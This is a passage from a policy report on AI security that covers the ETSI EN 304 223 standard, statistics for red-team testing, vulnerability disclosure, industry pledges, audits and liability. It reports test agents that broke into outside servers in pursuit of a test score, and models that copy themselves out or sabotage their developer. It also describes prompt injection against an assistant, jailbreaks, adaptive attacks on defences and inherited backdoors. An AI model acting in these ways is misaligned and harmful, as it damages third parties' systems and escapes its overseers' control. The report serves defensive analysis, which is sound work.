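| An unchecked connection at a testing partner | 5.1.2-7: due diligence on external providers ("shall") | Partial; no mention of checking networks |
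| A suspicious run that continued | 5.2.2-5: create and test an incident plan ("shall") | Partial; the plan need not consider the developer's own models |
| No monitoring of the tests | 5.4.2-2 and 5.4.2-4: analyse logs and watch behaviour ("should") | Weak |
| Intrusion into other organisations | 5.1.3-1: analyse threats and manage risks ("shall") | Weak |

Whether 5.1.3-1 covers an attack depends on its wording, which requires developers to manage security risks "to their systems". OpenAI's agents first attacked the company's own package server, which was clearly a risk to its systems, and containing that risk would also have protected Hugging Face. Anthropic's models attacked only other people's systems, so the company could have analysed every risk to its own systems and still missed the problem.

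The separation in 5.2.2-3 has a similar weakness. ETSI explains that it is particularly necessary because non-public training data should exist only in the training and development environments. Its purpose is to keep data in, so an assessor could pass an environment whose agents have unrestricted internet access, as long as no confidential data leaves it.

The standard also gives less coverage to systems that nobody plans to release. It requires a security assessment for released models, and it isn't designed for academics who test systems only for research. The exclusion for academics doesn't apply to OpenAI, but the model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The drafters evidently didn't regard such models as a major source of risk.

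It would be odd for a security standard to require closed networks and narrow permissions against a thief but leave them optional against an AI agent that can do the same damage, even though the drafters could argue that the agent is an AI safety problem outside the standard's scope.

The EU code combines the two by counting a model that copies itself out or sabotages its developer's work as a form of insider threat, and it lists sandboxes among the remedies. Like a dishonest employee, a model under test already has access and knows something about its surroundings. Anthropic likewise names its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a security risk alongside theft. The comparison has limits, since background checks don't help with models and few companies face a risk of 700 employees conspiring over a weekend. The code's measure is also meant to protect the developer and its weights,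 whereas the agents in July were after a test score on somebody else's servers.

Two small changes to EN 304 223 would close most of the gap. Provision 5.1.3-1 could include the risks that a system poses to others. Provision 5.2.2-3 could cover testing as well as development and tuning, and require developers to verify before each run that the environment allows only approved connections. To avoid burdening a start-up that tests a harmless image classifier, ETSI could limit the second change to tests in which the model has tools or reduced safeguards, much as the Australian guidance does.

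### Trying the walls from both sides

A reviewer checking the protection of the weights first reads the developer's written statement of which attacker it chose to defend against, and its register of copies. She searches the company's storage for unlisted files about the size of the weights and asks what they are. With the developer's consent, she then sends a large file of random numbers from a server that holds weights to an outside machine. In the 800-gigabyte example, the file should leave at no more than 10 megabits per second, and someone should call her within four hours.

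She checks the test environment from inside the sandbox. She tries to reach a website she controls, first directly and then through every service the agents can use. She also tries a credential from a run that finished the day before. Each attempt should fail and set off an alarm. If an outside company runs the tests, she does the same there and asks for the dated record of the last network check, which should predate the latest evaluation.

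She also runs an unannounced drill in which she asks the test team to stop everything. While they work, she keeps her own list of running agents, taken from the computing cluster instead of the team's dashboard. The drill ends when the last agent on her list has stopped.

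## Testing the system and handling reported flaws

A developer can attack its own system in a sealed test environment without endangering anyone else's. It must still decide how many attacks to try and what a good result would prove. EN 304 223 offers little guidance on either. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test every system they release "as part of a security assessment process". Provision 5.2.5-2 requires operators to test again before deployment, with the developer's support. Neither provision sets a method, a number of attempts or a pass mark.

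### Three kinds of test

Suppose the wholesaler's developer reports that the invoice agent reads the right amount from 99.5% of invoices. This says almost nothing about security. Afina and Mannsperger, in *Benchmark II*, a 2026 report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, separate three kinds of test:

- *Reliability testing* checks whether a system performs as its maker claims. The wholesaler runs old invoices through the agent and compares the amounts with the clerks' records.
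- *Robustness testing* checks whether performance stays acceptable on inputs unlike the training data, such as a crumpled scan or an invoice in an unfamiliar language. Nobody is trying to deceive the agent.
- *Security testing* checks resistance to deliberate attack. A tester writes invoices designed to make the agent pay too much.

The three kinds of test need different skills and methods, and passing one gives only partial assurance. The agent could score 99.5% on old invoices and still obey every hidden instruction, because the old invoices contain none to test it with. An agent that rejected every invoice would pass any security test but be useless. The standard's design requirement covers both attacks and unexpected inputs, but its testing requirement mentions only security.

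The distinction comes from Afina and Mannsperger's summary of a March 2025 conference on AI in defence, where it was made by a speaker from Advai, a company that tests AI systems and also sponsored the event. The speaker also advised testing throughout development, as bridge builders do. A flaw found in the last week leaves no time for a redesign. Both points apply equally to handling invoices. The wholesaler, for example, can check that its payment service refuses unregistered accounts before it chooses a model.

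### What a clean result proves

Many flaws in conventional software can be exploited every time, so a tester who knows how needs to try only once. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an attack by e-mail may fail 99 times and succeed the next time. A tester therefore has to measure how often an attack succeeds.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an attack that works on average once in 100 tries, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A stranger who can send the agent 100 malicious e-mails will probably succeed at least once, even though the agent has a 99% chance of resisting each one.

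The same formula shows what a tester can conclude from a run of failed attacks. Suppose 300 independent attacks all fail. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate consistent with this result is the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05 gives just under 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same answer.

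| Tests without a success | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If none of a tester's attacks succeed, an attacker who gets the same number of tries could still have a 95% chance of success. To lower that upper limit to about 10%, the tester needs roughly 30 times as many tries as the attacker will get, again with no successes. For an attacker with 100 tries, that means about 3,000 test attacks. Software can run that many cheaply, but few companies will pay people to write them.

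Limiting the attacker's attempts also helps. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give him less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The wholesaler could cap how many e-mails from unknown senders the agent reads each day, although a patient attacker could spread his attempts over several weeks.

### When the attacker learns

These figures assume that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Real tests and attackers violate this assumption.

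Testers often produce 300 attacks by rewording ten e-mails. If all the versions of one e-mail succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only ten trials. Even if every attack fails, the true success rate could still be 26%.

An attacker learns from failed attempts and changes the next one. If his chance of success starts at 0.1% per try and doubles after every ten failures, he has a 73% chance of getting through within 70 tries, compared with 7% if he learned nothing. Once he has a wording that works, he can reuse it or sell it. If one attack in a tester's list of 300 always works and the others never do, the average success rate across the list is 0.3%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time he uses it.

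*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting the attacks to each defence. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

A useful test report states what the testers knew about the defences, how long they had, whether they could adapt their attacks, and how often their best attack worked. Even then, the confidence limit applies only to the attacks they tried. This is a good reason to keep the wholesaler's payment limits, which don't depend on any success rate.

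### TS 104 216 and the choice of assessor

A customer who wants to know whether a system meets EN 304 223 needs a conformance assessment, which checks the evidence against each provision. ETSI says its companion document, TS 104 216, provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard, but techUK reported in January 2026 that the document was still in development. A company can conform to the standard without using TS 104 216, and the standard does not specify what evidence an assessment needs or who may carry it out.

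An older ETSI specification, TS 103 701, could be a model for testing AI systems. It accompanies ETSI's baseline standard for connected consumer devices, such as cameras and toys. The supplier first states which provisions it claims to meet and how. The assessor checks whether that description would satisfy the provisions, then whether the device matches the description. Manufacturers can do the assessment themselves or hire a laboratory. Germany's cybersecurity agency, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, valued the specification because it makes test results comparable.

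Comparable results will be harder to get for AI. Two laboratories that look for a default password on the same camera should reach the same answer. Two laboratories that attack the same model with their own prompts probably won't, unless the method also fixes how hard they try. In the meantime, an assessor can work out what to ask for from the provisions:

| Provision | Requirement ("shall") | Evidence to ask for |
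|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | The developer tests before release | A dated report on the released version, with the attacks, attempts and results |
| 5.2.5-2 | The operator tests before deployment | The operator's own results, with its own settings and permissions |
| 5.2.2-4 | Both publish a disclosure policy | The policy, and an answer to a test message |
| 5.2.2-5 | Both test their incident and recovery plans | Notes from the last exercise and the changes that followed |
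| 5.4.1-1 | The developer provides updates where possible | A list of flaws, with the dates of repair and notice |
| 5.4.2-1 | The operator logs actions | The complete record of one action that the assessor picks |

The standard only recommends independent testers, so a developer can also assess itself. A developer that prefers to hire someone has a growing choice of firms. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) counts 111 AI security providers in the UK, up from 66 in a study a year earlier. Of the 50 firms that answered its survey, 86% had heard of EN 304 223 and 45% knew it in detail. Penetration testing was the most common service, while services for retiring a system were limited or experimental. The firms described their own services after seeing only summaries of the principles, so the survey doesn't show how well they test.

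Afina and Mannsperger report a shortage of people who can evaluate AI, because training programmes teach students to build systems but rarely to make them fail. This leaves many buyers unable to check a developer's claims. The source is again a speaker from Advai, which benefits if customers believe this. The argument is still plausible, and buyers who can't judge a test will also find it hard to judge whoever runs it.

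### From norm (j) to a working inbox

Testers won't find everything, and some of the flaws they miss will turn up in the hands of customers, academics or hobbyists. UN norm (j) asks states to encourage responsible reporting of such flaws. Provision 5.2.2-4 turns part of this into a duty for companies, which shall implement and publish "a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". (ETSI follows its own advice. The opening pages of EN 304 223 tell readers where to report a vulnerability in the document itself.)

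For an AI system, coordinated vulnerability disclosure has five steps:

1. *Policy.* The company publishes an address for reports, the systems people may test, the limits they must respect, and the time within which it will reply.
2. *Triage.* Staff try to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. If an attack works once in 50 tries, three attempts will all fail 94% of the time, so they need about 150 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing it. Severity depends on what the system is allowed to do. The same injection is a nuisance in an agent that only reads invoices and an emergency in one that pays them.
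3. *Repair.* The developer changes the model, the software around it or the system's permissions.
4. *Notice.* The developer notifies system operators of the security update. They deliver it and explain it to end-users, as provisions 5.4.1-1 and 5.3.1-2.2 require.
5. *Publication.* The finder and the company publish the details, by common practice about 90 days after the report.

The process can work for models. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT could leak training data if a user told it to repeat a single word forever. They reported this to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also warned that blocking the repeated-word request would stop only their attack, because the model had memorised training data that another request might bring out.

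Of these steps, EN 304 223 requires the policy, the notices and, where possible, a security update. It sets no deadline for replying to a finder, so a company that takes six months to answer a report could still claim to conform. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the flaw.

### What counts as a vulnerability

In conventional software, a vulnerability usually lets someone do something the program was supposed to prevent. Nobody has written down everything a language model is supposed to prevent, so people disagree about what should be reported as a flaw.

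The cases are clearest when an attacker crosses a boundary between people. In June 2025, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained an entry, CVE-2025-32711, for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider's e-mail make the assistant disclose a company's internal data. The flaw was a form of prompt injection, and it got an identifier, as Lai and Spring recommended for AI flaws. However, the entry covers only that product and not the general weakness in language models, which no single supplier can repair.

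Jailbreaks are harder to classify than conventional security flaws. Some only get a chatbot to write something trivial, such as a rude poem, which threatens nobody's security. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon could lead to severe harm, but even then the user has not broken into anything. OpenAI's first bug bounty programme, in April 2023, excluded jailbreaks. Security staff have reason to want this exclusion, since they can't retrain a model and would be overwhelmed by reports of trivial outputs.

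People who find a flaw often can't tell which category it belongs to, and a narrow definition of what can be reported will turn away some who have found a serious one. It is better to accept all reports at one address and let staff sort them into security flaws, safety flaws and complaints.

### Shared flaws and repairs that come undone

A jailbreak often works on models from several companies, whereas a flaw in one web browser may not exist in another. Models fine-tuned from the same base can also inherit its backdoors. Someone who finds such a flaw may therefore have to warn a dozen developers, and each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If one developer fixes the flaw and publishes the details before the others have fixed it, attackers can use those details against the remaining models.

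An AI bill of materials can show which products descend from a faulty model. A common report format would also help, and according to Cadzow, ETSI was working on one for AI incidents in May 2025 (TS 104 158), with a scoring system and links to vulnerability reporting. Neither measure would reach everyone who has downloaded a model's open weights. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot replace the copies on other people's machines.

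The repair may fail, since a paraphrase can get past a new filter and retraining can undo earlier repairs. If the wholesaler's developer trains the agent to ignore payment instructions in invoices, the new version might also ignore due dates.

The best protection is a regression test that the developer runs before every release and expands with each reported attack. The test also includes paraphrases of those attacks that the developer did not use in training, and a few hundred ordinary tasks. The paraphrases show whether the developer has fixed the weakness or only blocked one wording.

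Under provision 5.4.1-1.1, developers must also have contingency plans for risks they can't fix with an update. The wholesaler can set its automatic payment limits to zero within a minute. Its clerks will be busier until the new model arrives, but the money will be safe from the flaw.

### Protecting the people who report

Someone who tests a company's model without permission may be breaking the company's terms of use and could lose her account. If she accesses a server or someone else's data, she may also break a computer crime law. In 2021, the expert guidance on norm (j) suggested that states consider protecting such researchers.

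In March 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues made three proposals for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*:

- Researchers use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of engagement.
- Developers run disclosure programmes that cover more than classic security bugs, and promise not to punish research done in good faith (a "safe harbour").
- New infrastructure passes each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

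The second has made the most progress. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, companies that sign promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules. The companies normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days after learning of them. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. Portugal went further in December 2025 by changing its cybercrime law to exempt good-faith security research from punishment if it meets certain conditions, including prompt reporting.

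These protections leave large gaps. The EU code covers only the most capable models and protects only evaluators to whom the company has given access, so it doesn't help a student who happens to find a flaw in an invoicing agent. A company's safe harbour binds only that company, so a researcher whose attack works on five models may need five safe harbours. The third proposal would help this researcher most, but it requires competitors to share the cost of a service that mainly benefits their customers.

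### The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines

Manufacturers can wait until a flaw is repaired to disclose it publicly, but they often have to tell EU authorities sooner. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. An example of a severe incident is a break-in at the manufacturer that lets an attacker insert malicious code into an update.

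| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a repair or mitigation is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer submits each report through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident response team, normally in the country of its main establishment. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report.

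The duties also cover products put on sale before December 2027, when the rest of the Act applies. The Act's standards are less advanced. CEN and CENELEC were working on standards for 41 topics in 2025, some of them with ETSI.

Whether an AI product falls under the Act depends mostly on how the customer gets it. A camera that recognises faces is covered, and so is a writing assistant that customers install, but a browser-only chatbot built on the same model generally isn't. The wholesaler's agent would probably be covered if its developer sells a connector that customers install on their accounting server.

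The Act's coverage of model files sold on their own is less clear, because the Act defines software as computer code and a file of weights contains only numbers. A company that sells weights together with the program that runs them would be unwise to rely on that difference.

Prompt injection fits the Act's definition of a vulnerability fairly well, since it is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. If a criminal uses it to steal files through an installed assistant, the manufacturer has 24 hours to report it after learning of the theft. A researcher's report alone doesn't trigger this deadline, because no malicious actor is involved. A user who jailbreaks a model on his own computer doesn't seem to trigger it either, because he owns the system and consents to the jailbreak.

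The deadline for the final report fits AI less well, because it runs from the day a repair or mitigation is available, and a retrained model may take months. A filter or a reduced permission is surely a mitigation, so the developer should start counting from the day it makes one available rather than waiting for the retrained model.

### Watching the system and testing it again

To report an attack within 24 hours, a company has to notice it. EN 304 223 requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them. A useful log entry for an agent contains the input, the versions of the model and its instructions, each tool call, the payment service's decision and the name of anyone who approved it. Without the version numbers, investigators can't recreate the system that made the mistake. Afina and Mannsperger add that large models can produce more logs than people can read without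 help from other AI systems, so operators should decide in advance which events trigger an alarm.

Failed attacks are among the most useful events to monitor. An attack with a 1% success rate fails 99 times on average before it first succeeds. If each failure leaves a trace, such as a refused payment or a filter warning, the operator will usually have dozens of chances to intervene. An agent that falls for only 1% of attacks can therefore be fairly safe if somebody reads the warnings, but is dangerous otherwise. Some failures leave no trace, however, because the model ignores the hidden instruction.

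Operators also need to compare outputs with reality. Afina and Mannsperger describe a public health model that was accurate at first and later overestimated cases by 140%. No attacker was involved, but slow data poisoning could produce the same pattern. The wholesaler can have a clerk process 20 random invoices a month without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the two sets of results.

Changes to the system also create risk. In another of their cases, a financial trading system failed disastrously within 45 minutes because its owners had installed an update on only seven of eight servers and had no automatic check. An AI operator can make the same mistake when updating a filter or a set of instructions.

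A new model also makes old test results much less informative. After 3,000 clean tests on one version, the operator still doesn't know the success rate on the next. Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests, but doesn't define "major". The wholesaler could repeat all its tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions change, and run a smaller set every night. This requires a supplier that announces changes and keeps the old version available for a while. Preview access and versioned interfaces, which the standard mentions as examples, both help.

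ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, a method for continuous, automated assessment of systems that change all the time, arguing that an audit at one point in time is no longer enough. It covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, and is meant to support the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. Continuous checks should catch a lost permission setting or a faulty update much sooner than a yearly audit would. They are weaker against attackers who adapt, because an automated test mostly repeats known attacks. The operator should keep adding new ones reported to its disclosure inbox.

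### Sending in a flaw

A reviewer can test the whole process by reporting a flaw. With one director's consent, she picks a harmless prompt injection that works about once in 50 tries and sends it to the published address under a name the staff won't recognise. She records how long they take to reply and how many times they try the attack. If they close the report after three failed attempts, the process is also flawed, because three attempts will usually miss an attack that works so rarely.

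Next, she chooses a report the company closed last year and runs the original attack against the live system, along with 20 paraphrases of her own. She compares the version number in the latest security test with the version now running. Then she picks a payment from the previous month and asks the staff to show her everything that led to it.

If the Cyber Resilience Act applies, she finishes on a Saturday morning by calling the person on duty, describing a hypothetical theft through the company's assistant, and asking who would send the early warning. Whoever would send it should have a login for the reporting platform and know how to reach the engineers before Sunday morning.

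## Getting private developers to do the work

The work described so far gets done only if companies pay for it. The UN norms address states, which build few AI systems themselves, and most of the texts that address companies are voluntary. Governments have tried to get companies to do the work through measures that range from pledges to fines.

### Three jobs for the same companies

Developers help write the rules. Companies contributed to the 2023 Guidelines, and their engineers sit on standards committees. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, he also asked companies to give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed its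 evaluation framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and that it doesn't plan to publish the details.

Developers also apply the rules and hold most of the evidence of whether they have done so, such as logs, test transcripts and lists of who can access the weights. Outsiders who find flaws have little say in how a company handles their reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that most channels for reporting jailbreaks require overly broad non-disclosure agreements, and that developers grade the reports by criteria they don't explain.

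OpenAI's Chris Lehane, quoted by IBM, gives a good reason to involve companies this closely: the government sees threats and has classified systems, while developers understand the models and know how to test them. But if one company proposes a rule, interprets it and supplies the only proof of compliance, outsiders can't tell whether it has complied. A pledge leaves all three jobs with the developer, whereas an audit lets someone else examine the evidence and a law lets legislators decide the final text.

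### Why developers spend too little

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent sells it to 200 wholesalers for €10,000 a year each. One weakness gives every customer a 2% chance per year of losing €60,000, so in an average year four customers lose a total of €240,000. Fixing the weakness would cost €150,000 a year, so the developer and its customers would together be better off with the fix. But the contracts cap the developer's liability at one year's fee, so the four customers can recover only €40,000 in total. If two of them also cancel, the developer loses another €20,000. Leaving the weakness in place therefore costs the developer €60,000 a year, less than half the cost of fixing it.

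Customers could change this by paying more for a safer agent, but they can't recognise one. A demonstration can show a buyer how fast the agent reads invoices, but not how well it resists attacks nobody has tried yet. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the result in the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling.

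Other victims have no contract with the developer. A supplier whose bank details leak from the agent's mailbox never chose the agent, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests.

Developers also have a commercial incentive to release products quickly. A developer that launches in March can sign up customers who won't switch when a more careful rival launches in June. The UN delegations that wanted product security to come before speed to market were evidently aware of this incentive.

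Developers have a stronger incentive to secure model weights, because a developer whose weights are stolen loses its own property. But it doesn't bear the harm the thief later does to others with the model.

### CISA's pledge

In May 2024, CISA invited makers of business software to sign a pledge and show progress within a year. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists its seven goals:

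- more use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password)
- no default passwords
- an end to entire classes of vulnerability
- more customers installing patches
- a published vulnerability disclosure policy
- fuller data in vulnerability reports
- more information for customers about intrusions

None of the goals is specific to AI, though all of them make sense for an AI assistant.

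The pledge has spread quickly, from 68 companies at the start to more than 250 later, by CISA's count. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, gives 367 for July 2026. So many companies have signed because the pledge demands little of them. CISA lets each company decide how to meet and demonstrate the goals, for instance by starting with a few products and publishing a plan for the rest. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* notes that the agency has little recourse against a company that picks only the targets it likes. CISA's Jack Cable told The Record that officials won't remove companies that fall behind because the pledge's value is in helping companies make incremental improvements faster than before.

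After six months, signatories told reporters that they had made significant improvements. Some of these are easy to check. For example, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to an announcement by the data company Snowflake that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, which a customer can test by trying to log in with only a password. It is much harder to tell whether the pledge led to this change, because criminals had used stolen passwords to break into many Snowflake customers' accounts in 2024, which already gave the company a strong reason to make it.

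### Scoring companies on their promises

AI companies made their own pledges at Seoul in May 2024, when 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and guard against insider threats. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and some missed the February 2025 deadline. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so a published framework may still set a low standard.

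The best evidence on whether such pledges work comes from an earlier set. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the security of model weights, the indicators cover cybersecurity practices around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

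Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what it promised. The two scorers agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the commitments evidently leave a lot to interpretation.

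The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Averages for individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with the government | 13% |

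Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, which can't be right, since five companies with at most two points each would average less than 21%.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had not promised to publish any. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that details about how weights are protected can also help a thief, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. They add that the promise is a poor fit for companies that mostly don't develop models. The 17% therefore measures disclosure, and actual protection could be much better. It could also be worse, because a company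 gets its point for describing a practice, and nobody verifies that the company follows it.

The results fit the argument about incentives. Every company published what its models can do, and the researchers attribute this to market forces. Customers pay for capability, and few choose a chatbot because it is protected against insiders.

On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies described work on red teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, reports from outsiders and public reporting.

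The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has met them, fit the company's business, and come with a public report, perhaps after six months. The report should also describe what the company changed because of its promise. These recommendations resemble the four-step method for turning a norm into a requirement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers: the company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes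 sure problems get fixed.

Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. EN 304 223 largely omits this risk.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and companies agreed on dates in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires its auditor and announces a process for the controls.
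- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

These commitments are better than those of 2023 because somebody can check on a given day whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor may start work a month before any minimum standards exist. Business Standard notes that the accord sets neither a common auditor nor a single test method, though the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards are ready, six auditors could approve six different levels of protection, and an outsider could not compare them.

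Developers have a legal reason to keep their pledges vague. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so a precise pledge carries more risk than a general one. A government that wants precise pledges may have to offer something in return, such as a contract or a defence against lawsuits.

### Public reports and industry bodies

In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme that asks companies to explain what they have done to follow the G7's Hiroshima code. Any developer can answer its questionnaire, which has a part on risk management and information security. Because the OECD publishes the answers, customers and rivals can compare companies, and a company that leaves an answer blank risks embarrassment.

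Companies take part voluntarily, and the OECD does not audit their answers. It is hard to tell how the scheme affects security, because a company that reports a good practice may have had it for years. It would help to ask each company what it has changed since its last report, and which document an outsider could inspect to confirm the change.

Industry bodies mostly work by sharing methods. The Coalition for Secure AI, founded in 2024 by companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, develops free guidance on subjects such as AI supply chains. The Frontier Model Forum is a much smaller group of leading developers. Its *Issue Brief* sets out baseline practices for protecting frontier AI, most of them taken from existing cybersecurity and drawn "loosely" from security by design.

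The forum's six members averaged 74% in the study of the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This difference doesn't show that membership improves security, because the members are among the largest developers, with more staff to write policies and more reason to publish them. An industry body also can't easily enforce a rule that its members find too expensive, since they can leave.

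### Buying only what meets the requirement

A customer can write a voluntary standard into a contract and refuse to pay if the supplier doesn't meet it. The standard then binds the supplier without new legislation, and the customer can ask for evidence that the public never sees.

Governments are the customers with the most leverage. From 2022, the US government required its agencies to collect signed statements from software suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed certain practices in NIST's development framework. In January 2026 it dropped this general requirement and left the choice to each agency. A signed statement is weak evidence that a supplier follows the practices, although a false one can expose the supplier to legal action.

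The approach is still in use elsewhere. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* describes a 2026 order that uses procurement changes to spread quantum-resistant encryption beyond the federal government. The same method could work for AI agents. For example, an agency could require a record of its supplier's latest security test, and suppliers would probably use the same test for their other customers.

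Defence buyers are further behind in setting requirements for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million on commercial AI in 2025, and argues that AI has no equivalent of the procurement standards and independent tests required for a new weapon.

Buyers can influence developers through procurement only as far as their bargaining power allows. A wholesaler that pays €10,000 a year can't dictate terms to its supplier, though 50 wholesalers buying together might be able to. Small buyers can at least ask vendors better questions, and Bright Defense suggests using CISA's list of signatories as a starting point for reviewing a vendor.

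### What an audit can find

In an audit, someone other than the developer checks the evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, comes close to requiring audits but does not oblige anyone to hire an auditor. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for not following its own framework, so a weak framework is safer for the company than an ambitious one. Illinois lawmakers took up independent audits in SB 315.

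The general approach matches the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended principles based on "trust but verify" without endorsing any particular bill.

Older industries show that a product can hold a security certificate despite basic mistakes. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) examined flawed products used to run industrial plants and found that 74% of them were certified. Many of the flaws were trivial, and the standards behind the certificates should have caught them. The study looked only at products with flaws, so it doesn't show how often certified products are insecure.

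Part of the problem may be that the company pays its own auditor, who has a reason to be lenient to keep next year's contract. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to a random group of polluting factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

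Smoke is easier to measure than resistance to prompt injection, so the result may not fully carry over to AI. But it is much better evidence than anything available on AI audits, and a legislator could copy the design. The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

### Liability and fines

The repair becomes worthwhile for the developer of the invoice agent once it is liable to each victim for €32,500 instead of €10,000. A fine can have the same effect. If regulators find the weakness in one year out of ten and fine the company €1 million, it should expect to pay an average of €100,000 a year in fines. Together with the €60,000 it already loses each year, that is more than the repair costs.

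The EU's maximum fines are far higher. Under the AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure applies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that violates the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5%. Neither set of security requirements applies before December 2027, so the effect of these fines is not yet known.

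New EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Injured people can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, and courts can consider missing security measures. The rules do not cover a business's financial losses, so the wholesaler still depends on its contract.

American companies more often face the question of whether their security was "reasonable". National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Coalition Calls for Collective Action as AI Changes the Threat Landscape* says this standard is changing quickly and predicts more class actions as AI-enabled attacks increase. An advantage of a changing standard is that it can rise as security practices improve. If most developers verify before every test that a sandbox is closed, a court may find it unreasonable to skip this check. Until a practice becomes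 that common, developers have to guess what a court will consider reasonable several years later.

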